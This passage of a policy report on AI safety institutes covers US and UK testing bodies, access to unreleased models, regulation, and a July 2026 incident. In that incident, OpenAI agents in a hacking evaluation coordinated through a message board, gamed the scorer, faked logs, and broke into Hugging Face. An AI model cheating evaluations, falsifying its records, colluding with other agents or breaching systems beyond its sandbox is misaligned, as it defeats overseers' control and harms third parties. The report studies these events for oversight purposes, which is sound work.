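People disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The remit supports MacKenzie's view on testing models for weapons risks and Carvao's on nearly everything else. The duty to resist foreign regulation is especially awkward for a testing body. If its scientists found a flaw in an American model that justified a strict European rule, publishing the result would weaken the position the centre has to defend abroad.

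In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out almost the same remit as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human abilities, but in the centre's remit it means the same commercial products as before.

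The centre has followed the 2025 text in one respect. Its latest published assessment covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its writing about AI agents that cheat on evaluations is also useful to any tester. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. The centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

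Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders cannot check when the centre publishes nothing.

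The centre's budget limits it at least as much as the wording of its instructions. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. A letter from members of the House of Representatives, available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), compares this with $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including computing, $10 million pays for 40.

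A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill text (House Science Committee, 2026) would also let the commerce secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency and whether it needs more authority.

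Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has taken over the most consequential decision. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies that had 60 days to set it up. But the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The NSA has the advantage of having no duty to sell American AI abroad. However, its results are secret, and the process covers cyber attacks, not biology or loss of control.

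### The international network drops "safety"

Institutes and offices from ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. According to its mission statement, the network planned to help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to minimise harm (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its four priorities were research, common testing practices, shared ways to interpret results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

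An early project shows how such a network can do work that a single institute would struggle to do alone. Singapore and Japan brought together experts to test whether models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and across five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) presented the results alongside a study of cultural bias in four models and the assurance pilot, which aimed in part to grow the market for third-party testing. The announcement came on 11 February 2025, three days before Britain removed bias from AISI's remit.

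In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The network now aims to build a shared science of measuring what advanced AI can do. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links this work to public trust, adoption, new jobs and business opportunities. It never mentions risk or harm, and "safety" appears only in the network's old name. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also mentions trust and "confident adoption". The American centre had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier, so the neutral name probably made it easier to keep all ten members in the network.

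The technical work can still be useful for severe risks despite the new language. In mid-2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide is for third-party evaluators and credits them with promoting trusted adoption. Much of the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, keep test conditions comparable, record results and draw out a model's full ability.

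Drawing out an agent's full ability matters a great deal when that ability is dangerous. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each try, a tester who allows one attempt will usually report failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A commercial tester who learns this from the guide could use it to test a bank's customer-service agent or a model that might attack a power station.

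Members have also published their own advice. Canada's institute argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or let a developer train on the questions. France's institute recommends first choosing which decision a test should inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper if they find something. This saves money, but a model may show a dangerous ability only after testers put in considerable effort, so a clean result from a light test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

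### Promoting and policing the same industry

The United States has twice had to deal with an agency that promoted an industry while protecting the public from it. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible both for encouraging them and for keeping their reactors safe. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who developed reactors, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

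The commission's job of promoting nuclear power affected what the public learned. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the commission revised an earlier accident estimate and found that a worst-case accident at a larger reactor could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not release the work until 1973. Promotion also affected research, as managers who wanted a new reactor type, the breeder, gave it priority over safety research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were already ordering.

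Around the end of 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of those reactors, because most of the cooling water escaped before it reached the simulated core. At public hearings that began in January 1972, some of the commission's experts questioned its safety rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency handled energy research and development.

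Separation only partly solved the problem. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the NRC. Staff who moved to the new agency had not necessarily changed their habits. More recently, critics have called the NRC too cautious. It has an incentive to be, because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for clean electricity. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

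The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with two duties, to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The transport secretary publicly vouched for the airline, which stopped flying about five weeks later under pressure from the FAA. Investigators partly blamed the FAA for weak oversight and for not requiring fire protection in the type of cargo hold the plane had. That October, Congress cut back the promotional duty and made safety the agency's highest priority. The FAA still has a legal duty to encourage civil aeronautics, but that duty now also covers the safety of air travel.

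The new wording could not make the FAA independent of the companies whose knowledge it needed. The FAA continued to let Boeing employees do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional inquiry criticised how much of the plane's certification the FAA had delegated. An agency that no longer has a duty to promote an industry can still defer to it if the industry employs most of the experts.

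### What changes when the institute has no powers

A national AI institute cannot license a model or order it out of use, so a developer gains less from influencing it than an airline would gain from influencing the FAA. AISI also avoids certifying models as safe, so a company has no certificate to display if the tests were weak. If AISI misses a danger, regulators and customers have not formally relied on its approval.

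But an institute can fail as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its accident study. An institute produces little besides information, so pressure on it will affect which dangers it studies, how it words a finding and whether it publishes. Such decisions are harder to notice than a bad licence, because nobody can point to a report that the institute decided not to write.

The lack of powers also makes AISI more dependent on the companies it tests than most regulators are on the companies they oversee. An aviation inspector can enter a factory without the manufacturer's consent. AISI needs developers to cooperate, and even the White House was able to interrupt its access for 17 days in September 2026. AISI's own government may want other things from the same companies. The press release that renamed AISI also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and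 help the economy grow. There is no sign that the agreement changed a test result, but it gave ministers another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models AISI tests.

The European Union's AI Office belongs to the international network, but it has legal powers that the national institutes lack. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. The office also works on innovation and the adoption of AI. It therefore both regulates and promotes the industry, somewhat as American agencies did in nuclear power and aviation before Congress separated the two roles.

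### The proposal to make AISI the anchor of British assurance

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that AISI anchor the domestic assurance industry. Under their plan, the sector would use Inspect as its shared software, AISI would help set public buyers' requirements for testing critical infrastructure, and UKAS would approve British firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this goes beyond a security research body's remit and would need a deliberate political decision, but they think no other public body is better placed to do it.

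The founding paper gives them some support, since ministers wanted AISI to work with assurance firms from the start. The economic evidence is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the ecosystem around AISI with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, but those are DSIT's figures for the whole assurance market, including developers that check their own products. They also date the roadmap's projection of almost £20 billion a year to 2030 instead of 2035.

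The better argument is that AISI could create paying customers for difficult tests. Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to adjust pumps and chemical doses. A commercial tester might check that the agent follows instructions on a normal day. AISI's staff know how agents try to get around restrictions, so they could require a test of whether operators can stop the agent while it is pursuing a goal, and whether it hides what it has done. If public buyers had to order that test, there would be a market for work on a small part of the loss-of-control problem.

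AISI would also bring some independence to the task, because it sells no tests. A committee of assurance firms might write requirements that its members can already meet. The work would also give AISI a role that does not depend on the goodwill of American developers or their government.

The obvious drawback is the staff time this would take. AISI has just over 100 technical specialists. If three wrote and updated the requirements for each of five sectors, such as power, water, health, transport and telecoms, and five more supported outside users of Inspect, the new work would occupy 20 people, or nearly a fifth of the total. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise the danger of overstretching these specialists, and suggest that doing fewer pre-release evaluations would free some capacity. But those evaluations would be hard to replace, because very few organisations have both early access to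 frontier models and secret knowledge about weapons, whereas many firms could learn to test a water company's agent.

The proposal would also change AISI's role. At present, no testing firm's income depends on AISI's opinion. Once AISI helped decide which tests public bodies must buy, it would have almost a regulator's power over the firms that sell them, along with a duty to help those firms grow. If an approved firm then missed a serious fault, AISI might have to admit that its own requirements were poor. Having UKAS approve the firms would reduce this conflict, but UKAS could only check them against the requirements it received.

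Another part of the proposal fits AISI's original instructions better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research, on neglected problems such as verifying developers' claims about their systems, identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. Few companies will buy such methods before they exist. In October, Narayan had already promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help with verification.

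Ministers could let AISI advise on what infrastructure tests should cover and leave the business department to find customers for British firms. The July reorganisation separated those jobs, and asking AISI to anchor the industry would combine them again.

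## National standing and access to unreleased models

AISI can offer expertise to regulators, utilities and testing firms largely because developers have let its staff examine models before release. This access has also become a source of national prestige. Britain owns none of the leading AI companies, but its ministers can tell other governments, investors and voters that British scientists see the most powerful models early.

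### How early access becomes influence

Britain's advantage began when it founded AISI, at a time when few other governments employed anyone who could test a frontier model. By May 2024, when the AI Security Institute published its *Fourth progress report*, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, a partnership with Canada's institute and plans for an office in San Francisco, close to the main American developers. Britain was also about to host a second AI summit, this time with South Korea in Seoul.

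Access to unreleased models helps AISI recruit, because researchers want to work on models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Better staff make the tests more useful to developers, who have a reason to share their next model because they get a free examination by people with access to secret knowledge about weapons. Other governments then ask for advice. Ten have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and Britain now coordinates their network.

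The economic benefits are less certain. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways counted AISI among Britain's advantages in the market for assurance technology. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar connection in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), suggesting that exporting assurance could bring both growth and influence over how AI develops. But a foreign bank that wants its chatbot tested may not care whether British officials saw the underlying model before its release. AISI's reputation probably helps British firms most with the few customers who want the difficult tests that AISI performs.

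Early access also adds less to a country's standing when other countries have it too. If ten institutes had the same access, AISI's tests would protect the public just as well, but ministers would have a weaker claim to national leadership. A government that cares mainly about standing therefore has a reason to keep access exclusive, even though one that cares mainly about safety should be glad to share it. A government focused on standing may also judge AISI by which models the institute receives rather than by what changes after the tests.

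The process can also reverse. An institute that stops receiving new models will find it harder to keep its best researchers, and developers will then gain less from working with it.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

No British law requires developers to give AISI their models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

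Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have it. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that only a set of American organisations could use it, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Neither company would comment on the White House's request.

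A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request applied "because they're American companies" and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, it is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But AISI had been handling unreleased models for years. British hospitals and banks also use much of the same software as American ones, so testing in America first gives American defenders a head start over British ones in fixing the same flaws.

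Even a request to wait can remove most of the benefit of early access. Suppose a developer finishes a model eight weeks before its planned release and American agencies take six weeks to review it first. AISI then has two weeks instead of eight. If AISI finds a serious weakness on the tenth day, the developer must fix it in four days or delay a launch that customers and investors expect.

Narayan told Parliament that the British government could not rely solely on developers to assess the dangers of their own products. He said ministers had worked for several weeks with the companies and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. The talks took place at a gathering of developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

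The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the change as a softer American approach to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether British lobbying, the completion of an American review or something else led to the reversal.

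On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about two other companies, so his statement does not establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have lasted longer, because Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story.

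The White House achieved all this with a request. It could have used stronger measures, as the US government did earlier in 2026 when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. AISI's access therefore depends on the consent of each developer and at least the tolerance of the American government, neither of which Britain controls.

### From promised rules to a voluntary system

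In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and it repeated the promise in office. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that ministers agreed AI needed its own legislation and expected to publish proposals shortly. They also planned to give AISI a basis in statute to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, but this might not have let AISI demand access to a model.

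Peter Kyle had also said that Labour would make companies' existing safety commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator with enforcement powers. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

The UK government waited to legislate partly because the voluntary arrangement seemed to work. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that on 8 July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that AISI already received recent frontier models before release. The White House's request became public eleven weeks later.

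MPs were already asking harder questions after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Howse reported the same day that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions".

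The government then took a limited step towards compulsion when, on 19 October, it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding AI-related cyber incidents and preventing them from happening again, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow.

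Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a more alarming account. She writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and punish those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine such broad powers. On her reading, the clause would let the government investigate suppliers to essential services, but it would not require every frontier developer to submit each new model for testing before release.

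In November Byrne's committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in British policy. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. The last of these matters a great deal because AISI can do little more than argue if a developer disagrees that a fault is serious, whereas a developer that agrees will probably fix it without a law.

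### The December argument over a testing law

On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release (Lin, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, Fortune, 2026). She made the request in a Doha Forum speech that CBS News also covered in *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). Metreweli was especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even if a developer corrects a later version, it cannot recall the copies people already have. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months.

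Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that Metreweli compared independent testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Governments enforce those checks by law, but in Fortune's account she made her request to developers and did not ask Parliament to legislate.

Speaking on the BBC the next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty. He feared that taking a legal step might mean Britain had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He said that much of the race was between the United States and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said that legislation would not simply remove the risks (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).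 Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's warning covers two different losses. British businesses might be unable to use a new model after its release, or AISI might no longer see models beforehand. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

For businesses, the best available figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that Smith cites. It found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so such a law might affect about 4 releases in every 100. The comparison is rough because the EU also has different rules on competition and data, and because a company could abandon Britain more easily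 than the much larger European market. The figures suggest that regulation causes some delay, but they give little support to the idea that one law would cut a country off from frontier AI.

Making AISI a regulator could reduce what companies share with it. A company that works with AISI by choice may lend it engineers or provide a version of the model without the usual safeguards. If the law required the company to submit a model, it might provide only what the law listed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for a narrow law on frontier safety but opposes making AISI a regulator, because this would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. A separate regulator could enforce the law, but companies might still worry that whatever they showed AISI would reach that regulator.

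The September dispute helps both sides. Byrne can point out that holding off on a frontier AI law did not stop Britain from losing access. Reynolds can answer that American officials interrupted access with a request and might do worse if Britain tried to regulate American companies.

A British testing law might not have ended the dispute. If the law had banned Anthropic from selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain until AISI had tested it, while the White House still wanted Anthropic to wait, Anthropic could have obeyed both governments by keeping the model out of Britain. A legal requirement works best when a developer is free to agree to testing but reluctant to pay for it, and much less well when the developer's own government objects.

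### The plan for the G20

The British government's alternative is an international agreement. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to promote a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants the compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and that he has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the negotiations finish. Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention in 2027.

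Developers are less able to avoid a testing requirement when many countries share it. Suppose Britain provides 4% of a developer's revenue. If Britain alone requires a month of outside testing, the developer might launch elsewhere and come to Britain later or never. If countries that provide 80% of its revenue all require the same month, leaving them would ruin the business. The rule also applies to competitors, so a developer that waits for a test does not lose customers to one that refuses.

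The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose companies develop most of the leading models, so it is a better place for such an agreement than a group of countries that mainly buy AI. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so either country could weaken "independent verification" to general encouragement. Reuters noted in October that Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, although his position seemed to be shifting.

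Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Its technical reputation would help Britain in that role, since negotiators need someone who knows which claims about a model an outsider can check. But the broker would be negotiating with a government that could interrupt its access to models. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, warned of nations "throwing up walls around sovereign capability" just as they become more dependent on one another. Britain's experience in September fits that description, even if she did not have it in mind.

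### Does dependence soften findings?

An institute that needs a company's goodwill might soften its criticism without being asked, and for entirely public-spirited reasons. Suppose AISI finds a weakness that a developer is slow to fix. Publishing the finding under the company's name would warn customers and put pressure on the developer, a benefit AISI values at 10. Keeping its access would let AISI get other weaknesses fixed over the next year, which it values at 40. If publishing raises the risk of losing access by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 4 and AISI should publish. If it raises the risk by 30 points, the expected loss is 12 and AISI does better not to publish.

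Now suppose that access would bring fixes worth only 20. Even with the 30-point risk, the expected loss is 6, so AISI should publish. An institute therefore has a stronger reason to avoid publicly offending a developer when it can do more good in private.

If depending on companies for access softens institutes' findings, the institutes are likely to criticise those companies less often, or more vaguely, than companies whose models they can test without permission. They are also likely to name companies mainly when the news is good or the fault no longer exists, and to use milder language after a threat to their access.

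There is some evidence of such a pattern. When AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, it reported that basic attacks defeated the safeguards of all five models it had tested, but identified the models by colour instead of name. The models were already public, so the need to protect unreleased products could not explain the choice. More recently, CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* describes AISI's finding that testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way, and that protection varied between companies. This is serious criticism, but a hospital choosing a model also needs to know which company's safeguards were weakest.

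The American centre has been blunter about companies it does not depend on. In 2025 it reported that agents using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The centre could download DeepSeek's models and had no early access to lose. But it is also instructed to assess the systems of America's adversaries, and DeepSeek's safeguards may have been much weaker. The contrast is therefore consistent with the claim about dependence but does not prove it.

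Yet AISI evidently can publish alarming results about a named American supplier. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company had given them before release. They named the model and reported that known techniques got around its safeguards in most of the cases they tried. Anthropic kept working with AISI afterwards. In December 2026, two months after the access dispute, Constantin reported an AISI finding that a pair of OpenAI's tools needed only five hours to beat the institute's toughest test of hacking ability.

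A finding that a model is excellent at hacking should worry the public, but it also shows customers that the model is highly capable, so its developer may be happy to see it in the news. A better test of an institute's independence would be a finding with no such commercial benefit, such as that a company's safeguards are worse than its rivals' or that it released a model despite an unresolved warning.

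Confidential reporting hides most of the evidence needed to settle the question. Suppose AISI tells a developer about 20 weaknesses and the developer fixes 15. A public statement that cooperation led to 15 fixes would be true, but readers could not tell whether the other five were trivial or the developer thought them too expensive to fix before launch. They also could not tell whether AISI wanted more time, or whether a "serious concern" in the private report became an "area for further work" in the public one.

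Some secrecy is necessary because details of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it, and even knowing that an unfixed weakness exists can help them. This risk justifies withholding methods, and often delaying publication until the weakness is fixed. Once the danger has passed, it is a much weaker reason to withhold a company's name or the number of warnings the company rejected.

Close personal links can also lead people to doubt an institution's independence. In her September letter, Onwurah said it was a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the research funder ARIA. She asked what safeguards were in place. ARIA is separate from AISI, and her letter is not evidence that anyone altered a finding. But few people in Britain understand frontier AI, and the companies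 that AISI needs are among their most attractive employers.

### The case for quiet cooperation

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to results that would be hard to get by publishing outside criticism. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan says the purpose is to find and fix such weaknesses before many people use a system. The clearest example is OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5 after AISI found ways to get the model to help with biological weapons. Those repairs protected more people than a scathing report six months after the release would have.

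The safeguards AISI tests have also improved. Over two years of testing, the time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. Developers did much of the work on these safeguards themselves, so the improvement is not all due to AISI. But a company has a reason to prepare when it knows skilled outsiders will attack its model before launch, and its engineers learn from the attacks that succeed.

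National prestige made ministers willing to fund scientists whose work has few paying customers. It also helped their institute survive a change of prime minister and the abolition of its department, because an institute unknown abroad would have been easier to cut. The pursuit of standing has favoured work on severe risks, since testing a frontier model for weapons dangers impresses other governments far more than checking that a hospital chatbot books appointments correctly.

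The benefit lasts only as long as ministers value the findings as well as the access. If AISI discovers a fault that a developer refuses to fix, publishing it could lose Britain access to the developer's next model and prompt Washington to complain to a minister. If AISI kept quiet, it could still say that it had tested the model first, but the public would remain at risk.

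## Severe risks that have no paying customer

Unlike AISI, a commercial tester needs a paying client. Some of the worst risks of advanced AI have no obvious client to pay for testing, even though the public has a great deal to lose.

### Why these tests do not sell

Suppose a £2 million programme of tests on an AI model would cut the yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster in Britain from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected benefit is £10 million a year, five times the cost, but only about 15p for each of the country's 69 million people. Collecting 15p from each of them is impractical, and a hospital that rents the model would gain far too little to pay for the tests itself.

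It is also hard to show a buyer how likely such a disaster is. Britain would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed if the yearly risk were 1 in 100, and a 99% chance if it were 1 in 1,000, so a decade without a disaster is weak evidence about which figure is right. A bank deciding whether to test for data leaks can look up what leaks have cost other banks, but buyers and insurers have no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

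There is no agreed pass mark either. A pharmacist can tell a hospital that a tenfold overdose is unacceptable. But if a model tries to get around its monitors in 3 of 10,000 trials, experts may disagree about whether the developer should retrain it, stop using it or keep using it under closer supervision. The rate also depends on how hard the testers tried to provoke the model, so a developer that pays for a more thorough test may get a worse score.

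Loss of control has all these problems. To test for it, evaluators give a model tasks that it could finish more easily by breaking a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule, hides what it did or gets past the people and software watching it. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and many depend on the company's own monitors and procedures. Only the company can let evaluators examine those, and the work can take months.

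When many agents interact harmfully, no single company may be responsible for the problem. If a travel company's agent and an airline's agent drive each other into making thousands of false bookings, each company can blame the other. Each may have paid to have its own agent tested, and both agents may have passed. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, while 1,200 form 719,400.

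Developers profit from AI that speeds up AI research, the same ability that worries outsiders. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments for the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI. Progress could also slow down, but if it sped up, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone had measured them or tested safeguards against them. An outside tester would need to know how much of the research AI does, how much time it saves and how carefully people check the results. Developers have commercial reasons to keep this information secret, and few hospitals or banks would pay for it.

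### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face combined loss of control with interaction among agents, and it began during a safety test. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model it tested had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

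Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to succeed. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages in a software package store that the other agents could also access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent account of what happened next. Two METR employees conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it.

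They could have stopped there, but some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected their cheating. Agents then spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate. Some altered the programs they were supposed to attack, and others tried to change the records of their own actions. Some ended their own runs early so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded.

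The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and some 700 joined the attack. They sent 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

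OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, emphasizes the agents' search for solutions more than METR's does. The two explanations call for different safeguards against another incident. A company that thinks its agents are stealing answers will hide the answers. If the agents are trying to fool the scorer, the company also has to protect the scorer and keep its records where agents cannot change them. METR found faked records of commands in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the ones it saw were small trials that a reader could easily spot. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

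OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had used a similar message board during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff advised that the run could continue. After the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. Only three days later did OpenAI find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

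OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or anything the agents did after 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that no outsider has investigated the events of 19 July, when agents took over part of the system that was running the evaluation. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

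### What an application test could have caught

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. No hospital or bank could have ordered an application test of the prototype, because no customer's application used it.

OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, and an application test might have revealed some of the same behaviour in it. Suppose a tester asks a booking agent for an appointment on a day when the clinic is closed, and lets it keep trying for an hour. The agent fails if it looks for an administrator's password or edits its own log instead of reporting that it can't make the booking. This test is close to the permission checks in IMDA's kit for agents, but the tester would have to include impossible tasks. By OpenAI's figures, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that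 agents discussed on the message board.

The customers' version might still have passed a safety test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running a model with the instructions and tools that customers' versions have could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Ordinary customers were therefore probably much safer than Hugging Face was. For the same reason, testing the customers' version would have revealed little about how the models behaved without those protections.

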